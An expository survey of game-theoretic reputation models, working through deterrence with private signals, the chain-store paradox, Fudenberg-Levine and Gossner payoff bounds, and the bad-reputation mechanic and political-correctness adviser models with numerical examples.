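# Reputation when a long-run player's private signals stay hidden

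## The basic model: hidden signals, visible actions

Reputation theory, a branch of game theory, studies how a player's past conduct shapes what others expect of that player, and how the wish to influence those expectations shapes conduct. In its standard model, one patient player meets a long line of opponents, each of whom looks at the record so far and plays once. The problem becomes harder when the patient player acts on private information. A state may retaliate because its intelligence services detected an attack, and an AI company may release a model because its own safety tests went well. Outsiders care whether the player did the right thing in the circumstances, but they see only the retaliation or the release, not what prompted it.

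*Marginal Reputation* (Luo and Wolitzky, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a state that fights half the time. The record looks the same whether the state fights exactly when it detects an attack or fights at random. Yet a potential attacker should treat the two policies in opposite ways, because restraint avoids a fight under the first but does not make one less likely under the second.

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of the 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the strategist Thomas Schelling argued that every coercive threat needs a matching assurance. "One more step and I shoot" deters only a listener who also believes that stopping will prevent the shot. The book's opening chapter, *The Diplomacy of Violence*, gives the limiting case, in which the prospect of certain death may stun a victim but leaves the victim no choice to make. Schelling thought that deterrent assurances become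 more credible over time, because each day that the adversary stays back and nobody shoots confirms them. This works when both parties know whether anyone crossed the line, but a newcomer who knows only when the shots were fired can't check the assurance in the same way.

### The repeated game

A repeated game is one game, the stage game, played period after period. The long-run player plays in every period and cares about future payoffs. Each short-run player plays once, sees the public record and maximises their payoff in that period alone.

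Future payoffs count for less than present ones: a payoff that arrives *t* periods from now has weight δ^*t*, where the discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1. Multiplying the weighted sum by 1 − δ turns it into an average on the same scale as a single period's payoff. A player is patient if δ is close to 1. The first hundred periods carry about 63 percent of the total weight at δ = 0.99, but less than 10 percent at δ = 0.999, so a sufficiently patient player can accept low payoffs for a long time while building a reputation if high enough payoffs follow.

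Before acting, the long-run player observes a private signal that the short-run players never see. A strategy is a rule that specifies, for each signal, which action to take or the probability of taking each action. Examples are "fight after a signal of attack and otherwise hold back" and "fight with probability one half whatever the signal". In the repeated game, the long-run player may also change the rule as the record grows.

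A strategy and the frequency of each signal together determine a joint distribution, which is how often each pair of signal and action occurs. Summing over the signals gives the marginal distribution, or marginal, which is how often the player takes each action regardless of the signal. Later opponents would like to know the joint distribution, but the record lets them estimate the marginal.

Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, observe that if everyone knows exactly whom they are playing, the game that remains after any history is identical to the game at the start. However often a firm has worked hard, customers in the theory have no reason to think it more likely to work hard tomorrow. Reputation models make the past matter by adding doubt about the long-run player's type. The rational type maximises its own discounted payoff, while a commitment type follows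 one fixed strategy whatever happens. Opponents may still be almost sure that they face the rational type. Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, defines a reputation as the opponents' belief about the type.

Opponents revise this belief by Bayes' rule. They multiply their previous odds between two types by the ratio of the two types' probabilities of taking the action just observed. If one type takes that action three times as often as the other, the odds in its favour triple. The odds don't change if both types take it equally often.

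The solution concept is Nash equilibrium, in which every player does as well as possible given the others' strategies. The rational type maximises its average discounted payoff, and each short-run player best responds to the behaviour expected from the mixture of types. Such games tend to have many equilibria, so theorists mostly look for lower and upper bounds on the rational type's equilibrium payoff.

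### The deterrence game

Luo and Wolitzky's first example is a small deterrence game. In each period, the short-run player first cooperates (C) or defects (D), where defecting stands for an attack. The long-run player then sees a signal, *c* or *d*, which matches the opponent's choice with probability *p* > 1/2, and either accommodates (A) or fights (F). Later opponents see the public record of As and Fs, but not the signals or earlier opponents' moves.

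Errors in such signals are common in practice. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2019), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, collect examples from cyberwarfare. While the Stuxnet worm was wrecking centrifuges at the Iranian nuclear facility at Natanz, the Iranians missed the attack and blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineering or domestic sabotage. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee raised a false alarm when it reported to the FBI that Russian hackers seemed to be going after its voter database. The Michigan Democratic Party had hired the hackers to simulate a Russian intrusion. In the deterrence game, missed attacks and false alarms both have probability 1 − *p*.

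The short-run player's payoff depends on both players' actions. The short-run player gains *g* from attacking a long-run player who accommodates, and loses *l* from cooperating with one who fights. From here on, *g* = *l* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9.

| Short-run player's payoff | Cooperates (C) | Defects (D) |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run player accommodates (A) | 1 | 1 + *g* = 1.5 |
| Long-run player fights (F) | −*l* = −0.5 | 0 |

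The long-run player's payoff depends on that player's own action and signal, with *x* and *y* both between 0 and 1.

| Long-run player's payoff | Signal *c* | Signal *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Accommodates (A) | 1 | *y* |
| Fights (F) | *x* | 0 |

This second table uses the signal where one would expect the attack itself. Luo and Wolitzky offer an interpretation that explains why. Suppose that a fraction 2(1 − *p*) of opponents, here one in five, are "crazy" and pick C or D at random. In this interpretation, the long-run player sees the opponent's move perfectly, and the 10 percent of mismatches come from crazy opponents who happened to pick the move a sane one would not have.

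If the game were played only once, deterrence would fail. Defecting earns the short-run player 0.5 more than cooperating, whichever action the long-run player takes, and the long-run player does better by accommodating after either signal. Hitting back therefore lowers the long-run player's current payoff in Luo and Wolitzky's game, and only its effect on later opponents could justify it. In the one-shot deterrence model in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024), by contrast, the defender prefers to hit back at an attacker.

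The calculations below use two cases. In case one, *x* = 0.3 and *y* = 0.4. In case two, *x* = 0.7 and *y* = 0.6. The commitment payoff of a strategy is what the long-run player earns from it when opponents expect it and best respond. With two signals and two actions there are four strategies that involve no randomness:

| Action after *c*, action after *d* | Opponent's payoff from C | Opponent's payoff from D | Best response | Commitment payoff, case one | Commitment payoff, case two |
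|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, F | 0.85 | 0.15 | C | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| A, A | 1.00 | 1.50 | D | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| F, F | −0.50 | 0.00 | D | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| F, A | −0.35 | 1.35 | D | 0.39 | 0.61 |

Only the first strategy, "accommodate after *c*, fight after *d*", deters defection. Against it, an opponent who cooperates receives 1 with probability 0.9 and −0.5 after a false alarm, with probability 0.1, for an average of 0.85. An opponent who defects receives 1.5 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.15. When the opponent cooperates, the long-run player receives 1 if the signal is right and 0 if a false alarm leads to a fight, so the commitment payoff is 0.9, or *p* in general. This is the highest figure in both payoff columns, so the first strategy is the Stackelberg strategy and 0.9 is the Stackelberg payoff.

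The 0.9 figure is the *pure* Stackelberg payoff. A player who could commit to randomising would do slightly better by fighting after *d* only about 42 percent of the time, just enough to keep opponents cooperative. That would yield about 0.92 in case one and 0.94 in case two. The pure strategy is much easier to follow, and it is the benchmark in Luo and Wolitzky's example.

The minmax payoff is what the long-run player can get whatever the opponents do. The worst they can do is defect every time, and the best reply is then to accommodate after both signals. This gives a payoff of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × *y*, or 0.46 in case one and 0.64 in case two. A working reputation for deterrence therefore adds 0.44 per period in case one and 0.26 in case two.

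Now consider the record. Suppose that the long-run player follows the Stackelberg strategy and that opponents cooperate. Signal *d* still appears in a tenth of the periods, so the record shows fighting 10 percent of the time, and every one of those fights followed a false alarm. Compare a player who ignores the signal and fights at random with probability 0.1:

| Signal and action | Stackelberg strategy | Random fighting |
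|---|---|---|
| *c* and A | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| *c* and F | 0 | 0.09 |
| *d* and A | 0 | 0.09 |
| *d* and F | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| **All A** | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| **All F** | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The two players' joint distributions, shown in the upper four rows, differ in every row, but their marginals, shown in the lower two, are the same. Cooperating earns an opponent 0.85 on average against either player, while defecting earns 0.15 against the first and 1.35 against the second.

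More data does not help an opponent distinguish between two strategies that make the observed actions equally likely. An opponent might wonder whether the long-run player is committed to the Stackelberg strategy or to fighting half the time regardless of the signal. Ten periods with nine As and one F, all against cooperative opponents, multiply the odds in favour of the Stackelberg type by about 40. If the alternative is instead random fighting 10 percent of the time, the same ten periods leave the odds unchanged, as would ten thousand periods against cooperative opponents.

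A rational long-run player might also have reasons to prefer one of these strategies to the other, and opponents can take those reasons into account. Fighting after *d* means giving up *y*, the payoff from accommodating, while fighting after *c* lowers the player's payoff by 1 − *x*. In case one these losses are 0.4 and 0.7, so the player loses less by fighting when the signal points to an attack. In case two they are 0.6 and 0.3, so the player loses less by fighting an apparently peaceful opponent. This might be true of a state that would rather raid a quiet neighbour than face an army already on the march. The question in each case is whether a patient player can build the record that goes with deterrence and count on earning 0.9, or whether opponents can look at that record, suspect the wrong strategy behind it and keep defecting, which would hold the player down to 0.46 in case one or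 0.64 in case two. Under Luo and Wolitzky's main theorem, the answer differs between the two cases.

### Noisy actions and signals that come to light

This problem is easily confused with a more familiar one, in which opponents see actions only through noise. Mailath and Samuelson describe a firm that chooses high or low effort while its customers observe an imperfect public indicator of quality. One bad result could be bad luck, but luck averages out over many periods, so customers can eventually tell high effort from low if the two produce bad results at different frequencies.

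To add this kind of noise to the deterrence game, suppose that later opponents read news reports about whether the long-run player fought, and that each report is wrong 20 percent of the time. A player who fights in 10 percent of periods will generate reports of fighting in 26 percent of them (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2), while a player who fights in half the periods will generate such reports half the time. An opponent who sees many reports and knows the error rate can therefore infer how often the player fights. Economists say that such reports statistically identify the action. Fudenberg and Levine's *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed* (1992) showed that a patient player's equilibrium payoff generally converges to the Stackelberg payoff when what opponents observe identifies the player's whole strategy. Luo and Wolitzky's general model also allows noisy observation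 of actions, as long as the noise leaves the actions identified. In their model, however, even a perfect list of actions fails to identify the strategy, because the list omits the signals.

The opposite change to the model is to reveal the signals eventually. For example, anyone can compare a weather forecaster's past forecasts with the weather that followed and, with enough days, learn their joint distribution. In the deterrence game, disclosing the signal after each period would soon expose a player who fights at random. That player would accommodate after *d* or fight after *c* in 18 percent of periods, and a single instance would rule out the Stackelberg commitment type. Luo and Wolitzky note that if opponents see past signals along with past actions, the older theorems apply and guarantee a patient player at least the Stackelberg payoff in every Nash equilibrium.

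That guarantee depends on commitment types. Best and Quigley (2024), in *Persuasion for the long run*, study an adviser who is credible only because they want to protect a public record of accuracy. When all the feedback is public, keeping the adviser honest often requires carrying out wasteful punishments, even if the audience can check accuracy perfectly. Publishing coarse summary statistics instead of the full record can avoid this waste.

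Acemoglu and Wolitzky report a related contrast for two long-lived rivals, again without commitment types. One side claims a share of some resource, and the other sees a noisy signal of the claim's size before deciding whether to accept it or start a conflict. If both sides see the signal, and extreme signals are informative enough, patient rivals can sustain almost any division with little risk of conflict, because both know when the signal has crossed the threshold that triggers conflict. If only the responder sees it, the responder is tempted to dismiss bad signals as bad luck. Within a large class of strategies, no equilibrium then leaves the responder any surplus, and this loss comes from the signal being private, since it is equally noisy in both cases.

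## 1978 to 2011: reputation when conduct can be read from the record

The first reputation models had no private signals. Opponents could see what the long-run player had done and in what circumstances, so with enough data they could learn the player's strategy. Between 1978 and 2011, economists worked out how much a patient player can count on earning in such games, and Luo and Wolitzky's theorem for hidden signals builds on their methods.

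### The chain-store paradox

In 1978 the German economist Reinhard Selten described a chain store that faces a new potential competitor in each of a fixed number of periods. The competitor enters the market or stays out. If it enters, the store (the incumbent) either accommodates it or fights, for instance by starting a price war. Each competitor sees everything that happened in earlier periods. The payoffs below follow the version in Wolitzky's 2024 lecture, with numbers filled in.

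| Outcome | Incumbent's payoff | Competitor's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Competitor stays out | 2 | 0 |
| Competitor enters, incumbent accommodates | 0 | 1 |
| Competitor enters, incumbent fights | −1 | −1 |

Suppose the game lasts 1,000 periods. In the last period the incumbent has no later competitors to deter, so it accommodates, and the last competitor therefore enters. Nothing the incumbent does in period 999 can change this, so it accommodates then too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier period, so every competitor enters and the incumbent never fights.

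According to *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* (Dilmé and Kolb, 2026), Selten thought this implausible because competitors who had watched several fights would change their expectations. Wolitzky asks what the 101st competitor should do if the incumbent has fought the first hundred, contradicting the theory's prediction each time.

In 1982 David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, resolved the paradox by adding a small probability that the incumbent is a "tough" commitment type that always fights. The old prediction that rational incumbents always accommodate then no longer holds. If they did, a single fight would convince all later entrants that the incumbent was tough and keep them out, so a rational incumbent would want to fight.

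Suppose instead that competitors initially think the incumbent is tough with probability 1 percent. We can work backwards from the last period, when a rational incumbent still accommodates, so the competitor enters if the probability of toughness is below 1/2. If that probability is also below 1/2 in period 999, a rational incumbent can't fight every time in equilibrium, because a fight would then carry no information and the last competitor would enter anyway. It fights just often enough that a fight raises the probability of toughness to exactly 1/2. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a fight in period 999 is then twice the current probability of toughness, so the competitor enters only if the probability of toughness is below 1/4.

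The cutoff is 1/8 in period 998 and halves with each earlier period. In period 994 it is 1/128, which is less than 1 percent. The first 994 competitors therefore stay out, and entry is possible only in the last six periods. If the game were a thousand periods longer, entry would still be possible only in the last six.

### News about the incumbent's type

Competitors in the 1982 models learn about the incumbent only from its responses to entry. Dilmé and Kolb add a public signal about the incumbent's type at the end of every period. If the incumbent is rational, the signal tends to lower its reputation for toughness whatever it does, so the reputation it gained from a costly fight fades.

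Dilmé and Kolb prove that long games still produce full deterrence if the cost of a fight is at or below a threshold. Above the threshold, the first competitor enters no matter how long the game is, provided the initial probability of toughness is low enough. The threshold stays finite as the incumbent becomes more and more patient, even though the value of keeping everyone out forever grows without limit.

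One of their numerical examples helps explain why. The incumbent earns 1 in each period without entry and loses 5 in each fight, while a competitor gains 1 if the incumbent accommodates and loses 1 if it fights. The signal is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5 and a mean of 1 if the incumbent is tough or 0 if it is rational. If the incumbent is rational, each signal lowers the log odds of toughness by 2/9 on average. When reputations are low to begin with, the reputation gained from a fight lasts fewer than six periods on average before the next competitor enters. The incumbent therefore loses 5 in a fight and gets fewer than five quiet periods in return, worth 1 each. Without the signals, an incumbent with a discount factor of only 0.95 would achieve full deterrence in long games as long as it lost less than 19 in each fight.

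Dilmé and Kolb note that if the same game had no fixed end date, full deterrence would be an equilibrium however informative the news was, though not necessarily the only one.

### Fudenberg and Levine's counting argument

The 1982 results also depend on which commitment type the theorist adds. A small chance that the incumbent always accommodates would change nothing. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin showed in 1986 that, in games among long-run players, a theorist can support a wide range of payoffs by choosing suitable commitment types. A more general theory would have to allow for many types at once, but this makes the equilibrium very hard to solve for.

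Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, avoided this difficulty by looking for a lower bound on the patient player's payoff that holds in every equilibrium. Their argument is easiest to see in the product-choice game from Mailath and Samuelson's survey. Each period, a firm chooses high or low effort while a new customer chooses a customised or standard product. The firm's payoff comes first in each cell.

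| | Customised | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| High effort | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Low effort | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The firm always earns 1 more in the current period from low effort than from high effort. A customer prefers the customised product only if the probability of high effort exceeds one half. High effort is the pure Stackelberg action, the one the firm would most like to commit to, and gives it a payoff of 2. If the game has no last period and customers know that the firm is rational, a patient firm can earn any payoff from 1 to 2 in some equilibrium. In the lecture slides *Reputation*, Manea contrasts such "anything goes" results with Fudenberg and Levine's theorem, which overturns them once customers allow for the possibility that the firm is a commitment type.

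Suppose that customers initially give probability 0.01 to a type that always works hard, and that a rational firm decides to copy this type. Customers see its effort after each period. By Bayes' rule, each observation of high effort changes the probability of the commitment type as follows:

new probability = old probability ÷ probability that the customer gave to high effort.

The probability that the firm is the commitment type therefore never falls while the firm works hard, and it at least doubles each time a customer had given high effort a probability of one half or less. Starting from 0.01, it can double at most six times, to 0.64, because a seventh doubling would take it above 1. So at most six customers can expect high effort with probability one half or less, and all the others choose the customised product.

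For a general threshold *q* and prior probability μ₀, observers give the Stackelberg action a probability below *q* in at most log μ₀ / log *q* periods. The doublings also explain the six in the chain-store example, where the cutoffs halved with each step back from the end.

In the worst case for the firm, the six unconvinced customers come first. The firm earns 0 from each of them and 2 from every later customer, for an average discounted payoff of 2δ⁶, or about 1.88 at δ = 0.99. A rational firm can always copy the commitment type, so it earns at least this much in every Nash equilibrium. This lower bound approaches 2 as δ approaches 1.

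Customers need not come to believe that the firm is the commitment type. If they expect a rational firm to work hard too, they can't infer the firm's type from hard work, but they buy the customised product anyway. The theorem is about payoffs, so in equilibrium the firm need not work hard in every period, as long as its payoff is at least as high as it would be if it did.

The prior may also include any number of other commitment types, however strange, because the maximum number of unconvinced customers depends only on the probability of the type that the firm copies. That dependence is weak, since cutting the probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the maximum only from 6 to 13. For any fixed δ, however, the guarantee disappears as the probability goes to zero.

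The assumption that each customer plays only once matters more. A long-lived customer might expect high effort as long as she buys the standard product, but fear that the firm would punish her for switching. Wolitzky points out that no record of high effort would disprove this fear, because the record contains no periods in which she switched. The 1989 result therefore does not generally hold when the audience is also a long-run player, even a much less patient one.

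### Noisy records and confirmed best responses

Counting works because observed high effort can only raise the probability of the commitment type. If customers see only a noisy indicator of effort, an unlucky result can lower that probability even after high effort. The same problem arises if the commitment type randomises, because even a perfectly observed action is only noisy evidence of the probabilities behind it. Fudenberg and Levine addressed both cases in *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed*. If the firm copies the commitment type, the probability of that type still never falls on average. They used martingales (sequences of random quantities whose expected next value equals the present one) to bound the number of periods in which customers expect the wrong distribution of results.

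Expecting the right results is enough only if one strategy alone could have produced them. To handle the remaining cases, Fudenberg and Levine introduced confirmed best responses. Let *P*(*s*, *r*) be the probability distribution of what becomes public in a period when the long-run player uses strategy *s* and the short-run player responds with *r*. The response *r* is a 0-confirmed best response to *s* if there is some strategy *s*′ such that

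- *r* is a best response to *s*′, and
- *P*(*s*, *r*) = *P*(*s*′, *r*).

A short-run player could choose *r* because of a mistaken belief in *s*′ and never discover the mistake from the public record. An ordinary best response always qualifies, since *s*′ can be *s* itself. An ε-confirmed best response allows the two distributions to differ by up to ε.

The lower bound is what the long-run player would earn from a commitment strategy with positive prior probability against the *least* favourable 0-confirmed best response. A sufficiently patient player earns at least this much, up to an arbitrarily small error, in every Nash equilibrium. The upper bound is the most that the player could earn from any strategy against the *most* favourable 0-confirmed best response. This bound holds because, if the rational type has positive prior probability, opponents also learn to predict the results of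 its play. It therefore can't profit forever from expectations that the record contradicts.

Suppose customers see good results two thirds of the time after high effort and one third of the time after low effort. Only constant high effort produces good results two thirds of the time, so customers can identify it from the results, and buying the customised product is the only 0-confirmed best response. A patient firm can therefore secure a payoff of 2. If customers also think the firm could be a type that exerts high effort two thirds of the time, the guarantee rises to 2⅓. The upper bound is 2.5, the payoff from exerting high effort just often enough to keep customers buying the customised product. A firm can't average 3, because customers would have to keep expecting high effort while seeing the results of low effort.

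Noise makes commitment types more important in one respect. Mailath and Samuelson consider a firm whose customers are sure it is rational, see results with exactly these frequencies and also see earlier customers' choices. The repeated game then has only one sequential equilibrium outcome (sequential equilibrium is a refinement of Nash equilibrium), in which the firm shirks in every period and earns 1. If customers instead assign a small probability to the firm being a hard-working type, a patient firm earns at least about 2.

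### Gossner's bound

Gossner (2011), in *Simple Bounds on the Value of a Reputation*, replaced the martingale arguments with a shorter proof based on relative entropy. An earlier paper, Gossner and Tomala (2008), in *Entropy bounds on Bayesian learning*, had used this measure to bound the average errors of an observer who learns about a random process. If outcomes follow distribution *p* but an observer predicts *q*, the relative entropy is

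d(*p*‖*q*) = Σ *p*(*x*) log [*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)],

where the sum runs over all outcomes *x* and the logarithm is natural. It is zero if the prediction is exactly right and positive otherwise.

Suppose again that the firm copies the hard-working type, which has a prior probability of 0.01. Before play starts, customers' beliefs assign a probability to every possible record of the first *t* periods. One percent of this forecast comes from the hard-working type, so customers give any record at least 0.01 times its true probability. The ratio *p*/*q* is therefore never above 100, and the relative entropy of the whole forecast is at most log 100, or about 4.6. For a general prior μ₀ the bound is −log μ₀, however many periods the record covers.

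The chain rule for relative entropy then splits the error in forecasting the whole record into the expected errors in forecasting each period, given what came before. The expected total of all customers' prediction errors over the infinite game is therefore at most 4.6.

This total limits how many errors of a given size customers can make. When customers see effort directly, a customer who gives high effort a probability of one half makes an error of log 2, or 0.69. Dividing 4.6 by 0.69 gives 6.6, which reproduces the earlier limit of six. With the noisy results from the example above, the same customer makes an error of only 0.057, because the results are less surprising. The limit is then about 81 such periods on average.

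Mailath and Samuelson show how to turn the budget into a payoff guarantee for any discount factor. Let *e* be the smallest prediction error at which a customer might choose the standard product. In the product-choice game, as long as the result is positive, a firm that can copy the hard-working type earns at least

2 × [1 − (1 − δ)(−log μ₀)/*e*].

With a prior of 0.01, this gives:

| Discount factor δ | Customers see effort | Customers see noisy results |
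|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.87 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 1.99 | 1.84 |
| 0.9999 | 2.00 | 1.98 |

A guarantee of 0.37 is useless, since a firm that always shirks earns at least 1. As the firm becomes more patient, its guaranteed payoff approaches the same limit with a noisy record as with an exact one, but with the noisy record the firm has to be more than ten times as patient for a comparable guarantee.

### How fast observers learn

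Luo and Wolitzky use Gossner's result in a form that counts periods. They measure the error in a period by the largest gap between the predicted and the true probability of any public outcome. By Pinsker's inequality, a gap above η implies a relative entropy above η²/2. The whole budget is −log μ₀, so the expected number of periods with an error above η is less than

−2 log μ₀ / η².

For a prior of 0.01 and η = 0.1, observers predict every outcome's probability to within ten percentage points, allowing for about 921 exceptions on average.

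The limit of 921 periods depends neither on δ nor on which equilibrium is played. Requiring more precision by halving η to 0.05 raises it to about 3,700, while cutting the prior to 0.0001 only doubles it from 921 to about 1,840. The 921 periods span two and a half years if the player acts daily, but almost 77 years if the player acts monthly. If they all came at the start, they would carry 60 percent of the total weight in the player's payoff at δ = 0.999, and 9 percent at δ = 0.9999.

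These are worst-case figures, and the formula gives a higher limit than necessary. Probabilities sum to one, so if the prediction for one outcome is too high by η, the predictions for the others must be too low by η in total. Taking this into account cuts the limit by a factor of four, to about 230. The bad periods need not come first or in a row, so a player could have a good reputation for a long time and then face a few doubtful opponents.

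A reputation may not last even when the theorem holds. Martin Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson proved in 2004 that, if monitoring is noisy enough for any result to be possible after any action, opponents eventually learn that a rational player is not the commitment type, at least when that type's behaviour isn't already an equilibrium of the one-period game. One bad result hardly affects a very good reputation, so a firm with such a reputation gains by shirking now and then, and over a long enough time the results reveal that it isn't the commitment type. The payoff guarantee still holds because, for any given δ, the early periods dominate the discounted average and the reputation may disappear much later. Reputations can survive if the player's type occasionally changes, as when a firm gets new owners, because observers then never become quite sure whom they are facing.

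### When the record does not identify the strategy

When the record identifies the long-run player's strategy and the prior includes enough commitment types, Fudenberg and Levine's two bounds generally meet at the Stackelberg payoff. Without identification, the least favourable 0-confirmed best response may be very bad for the long-run player, so the lower bound may guarantee almost nothing.

Fudenberg and Levine already had an example of this in 1989, which Mailath and Samuelson present as a purchase game. A customer decides whether to buy, and the firm chooses its effort only after a sale. Both earn 1 from a sale with high effort. With low effort the firm earns 2 and the customer loses 1, and both get 0 if there is no sale. A customer who expects low effort doesn't buy, and the record is then the same as if the firm had been ready to work hard. Not buying is therefore a 0-confirmed best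 response to high effort, and the lower bound on the firm's payoff is 0. The firm earns exactly 0 in some equilibrium, even if customers give positive probability to the hard-working type.

The chain store can demonstrate its toughness more easily than the firm in the purchase game can demonstrate its quality. Competitors also see whether the incumbent fights only after entry, but entry is what the incumbent wants to prevent. A competitor who doubts the incumbent's toughness enters, which gives the incumbent a chance to fight. In the purchase game, a customer who doubts the firm doesn't buy, so the firm has no chance to show her that she is wrong.

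With private signals, the long-run player acts in every period, but opponents may predict the frequency of each action perfectly while believing in the wrong rule for choosing it. Their prediction error is then zero, so Gossner's budget doesn't limit how long they can keep responding to the wrong rule. In the deterrence game, attacking is a 0-confirmed best response even to the Stackelberg strategy, so the old lower bound is far below 0.9. The payoff is low in the purchase game, but a low bound alone doesn't prove that it is low in the deterrence game. The 1992 and 2011 bounds don't account for which of the rules that fit the record a rational player would want to follow.

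## 2001 to 2012: how hidden information can make reputation harmful

In the models so far, a small doubt about the long-run player's type often raised the payoff a patient player could count on, and at worst it guaranteed nothing. Ely and Välimäki (2003), in *Bad Reputation*, built a model in which such a doubt destroys all the gains from trade. Their long-run player is a car mechanic who wants to look good to the next customer. Car repair is a standard example of a credence good, a term Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, use for goods and services where the expert knows more than the customer about what the customer needs.

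### The mechanic game

Each period, a new motorist either hires the mechanic or stays away. If hired, the mechanic examines the car, learns whether it needs a new engine or a tune-up (each is equally likely), and chooses one of the two repairs. The motorist's payoff is *u* from the right repair, −*w* from the wrong one and 0 from staying away, where *w* > *u* > 0. Later motorists see who hired the mechanic and which repairs followed, but they never learn the diagnoses or the results. The calculations below use *u* = 1 and *w* = 2.

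| Repair if the car needs an engine, repair if it needs a tune-up | Motorist's average payoff | Share of cars that get a new engine |
|---|---|---|
| Engine, tune-up (honest) | 1 | 50% |
| Engine, engine | −0.5 | 100% |
| Tune-up, tune-up | −0.5 | 0% |
| Tune-up, engine | −2 | 50% |

The rational mechanic has the same payoffs as the motorist, so their interests don't conflict. If motorists were certain that the mechanic was rational, honest repair in every period would be an equilibrium at any discount factor, and both sides would earn a payoff of 1. Ely and Välimäki add a small probability that the mechanic is a bad commitment type who replaces every engine.

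Motorists could distinguish this bad type from an honest mechanic by counting engine replacements, but an honest mechanic can't show later motorists that any particular engine needed replacing. This difficulty differs from the one in the deterrence game, where two very different strategies can have the same marginal.

Suppose motorists think there is a 1 percent chance that the mechanic is bad, and they expect a rational mechanic to repair honestly. Each new engine then doubles the odds that the mechanic is bad, while a single tune-up rules the bad type out. Motorists hire the mechanic as long as the probability of the bad type is at most 2/3. If the first seven cars all get new engines, that probability rises to 56 percent. An eighth would take it to 72 percent, and nobody would hire the mechanic again, because without customers the mechanic can't do any repairs that might change motorists'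 minds.

Suppose the record shows only engine replacements, seven of them, and the eighth car also needs an engine. A rational mechanic who replaces it earns 1 today and 0 in every later period, for a discounted average of 1 − δ. A mechanic who does a useless tune-up instead loses 2 today but proves that they aren't the bad type, and then earns 1 in every later period, for an average of −2(1 − δ) + δ. At δ = 0.9, the right repair yields 0.1 and the wrong one yields 0.7. *Reputation in Markets* (Wolitzky, 2024) shows that, in general, the wrong repair is better for the mechanic if δ is above (*u* + *w*)/(2*u* + *w*), which is 3/4 here.

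The eighth motorist can work this out too. Whatever the diagnosis, a rational mechanic would now do a tune-up and a bad one would replace the engine. Either way the motorist expects to lose 0.5, and so stays away despite a 44 percent chance that the mechanic has the same interests. But if nobody hires a mechanic with seven engine replacements on record, a mechanic with six will want to avoid a seventh, and the same reasoning applies at each step back to an empty record. Even the first motorist therefore stays away, despite being 99 percent sure that the mechanic is rational.

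This resembles the backward reasoning in the chain-store paradox, except that it starts from the worst record motorists would tolerate instead of the last period, so it needs no end date. Wolitzky's proof makes this precise by starting from the highest probability of the bad type at which any motorist would hire the mechanic. A motorist hires only if a rational mechanic is likely enough to do the right repair, so a new engine always raises the probability of the bad type by at least some minimum amount. If the limit were above zero, there would be a record just below it at which motorists still hire, but one more engine would push the probability over the limit. A patient mechanic would never replace an engine at that point, so motorists wouldn't hire, which is a contradiction. The limit must therefore be zero.

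### Why patience makes it worse

In Fudenberg and Levine's model, patience helped because a patient player could accept early losses in return for a good reputation. The mechanic also accepts a loss to gain a good reputation, but the customer shares that loss and so refuses to take part.

For a mechanic with δ = 0.5, the right repair after seven engines is worth 0.5 and the wrong one −0.5, so this mechanic is honest at every record. Motorists know this and stop hiring only if the first eight repairs are all engine replacements. The probability that the first eight cars all need engines is 1 in 256, and the mechanic's expected average payoff is above 0.999. A mechanic with δ = 0.9 earns nothing, because motorists expect that mechanic to make wrong repairs to avoid such a run.

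This calculation assumes that motorists always hire a mechanic whom they know to be rational. Theorists call this a renegotiation-proof equilibrium, since neither side would want to renegotiate the arrangement. Without the assumption, motorists might avoid even a mechanic who has proved not to be bad. The mechanic would then gain less from doing a tune-up, and could keep making honest repairs for a while. Ely and Välimäki's main theorem covers these equilibria too. As Wolitzky explains it, motorists must rarely hire a proven mechanic in such equilibria, since otherwise mechanics would again be too tempted to prove themselves. The rational mechanic's payoff therefore still falls to zero in every Nash equilibrium as δ approaches 1.

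In the purchase game, a payoff of 0 was only one of the possible equilibrium outcomes. In the mechanic game, adding just a small chance of a bad type to the version where honest repair works perfectly leaves a patient player with no good equilibrium.

### Morris's honest adviser

Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, had already found a related effect among advisers. His leading example is a social scientist who is not racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor way to address racism. If the social scientist says so, a policy maker will be more likely to think the social scientist is racist and to discount the social scientist's advice on other questions. The social scientist may therefore recommend affirmative action, and the policy maker learns little from the recommendation because they understand this incentive.

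In the formal model, the state of the world is 0 or 1 with equal probability. An adviser receives a signal that is right with probability γ, here 3/4, and reports 0 or 1 to a decision maker. The decision maker then chooses a number and wants it to be as close as possible to the state. A good adviser wants the same thing, while a bad adviser always wants a higher number. The state becomes public after the decision, but the adviser's signal never does. The two then play once more with a new state and a new signal.

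In the second period the adviser no longer has a reason to protect a reputation. If messages carry any information, the good adviser tells the truth and the bad one always reports 1. The decision maker gives more weight to a report of 1 when the adviser is more likely to be good. A good adviser therefore wants a good reputation in the first period only to be more useful in the second.

Suppose that the adviser is equally likely to be good or bad, that the good adviser tells the truth in the first period, and that the bad adviser cares equally about the two periods. The bad adviser then always reports 1, and Bayes' rule gives these probabilities that the adviser is good:

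| First-period report | State turns out to be 0 | State turns out to be 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 20% | 43% |

An adviser's reputation falls from 50 to 43 percent after a report of 1, even when the report turns out to be right. It rises to 100 percent after a report of 0, even a wrong one, because a bad adviser would never have reported 0. Morris proves that in every informative equilibrium a report of 1 lowers the adviser's reputation whatever the state turns out to be.

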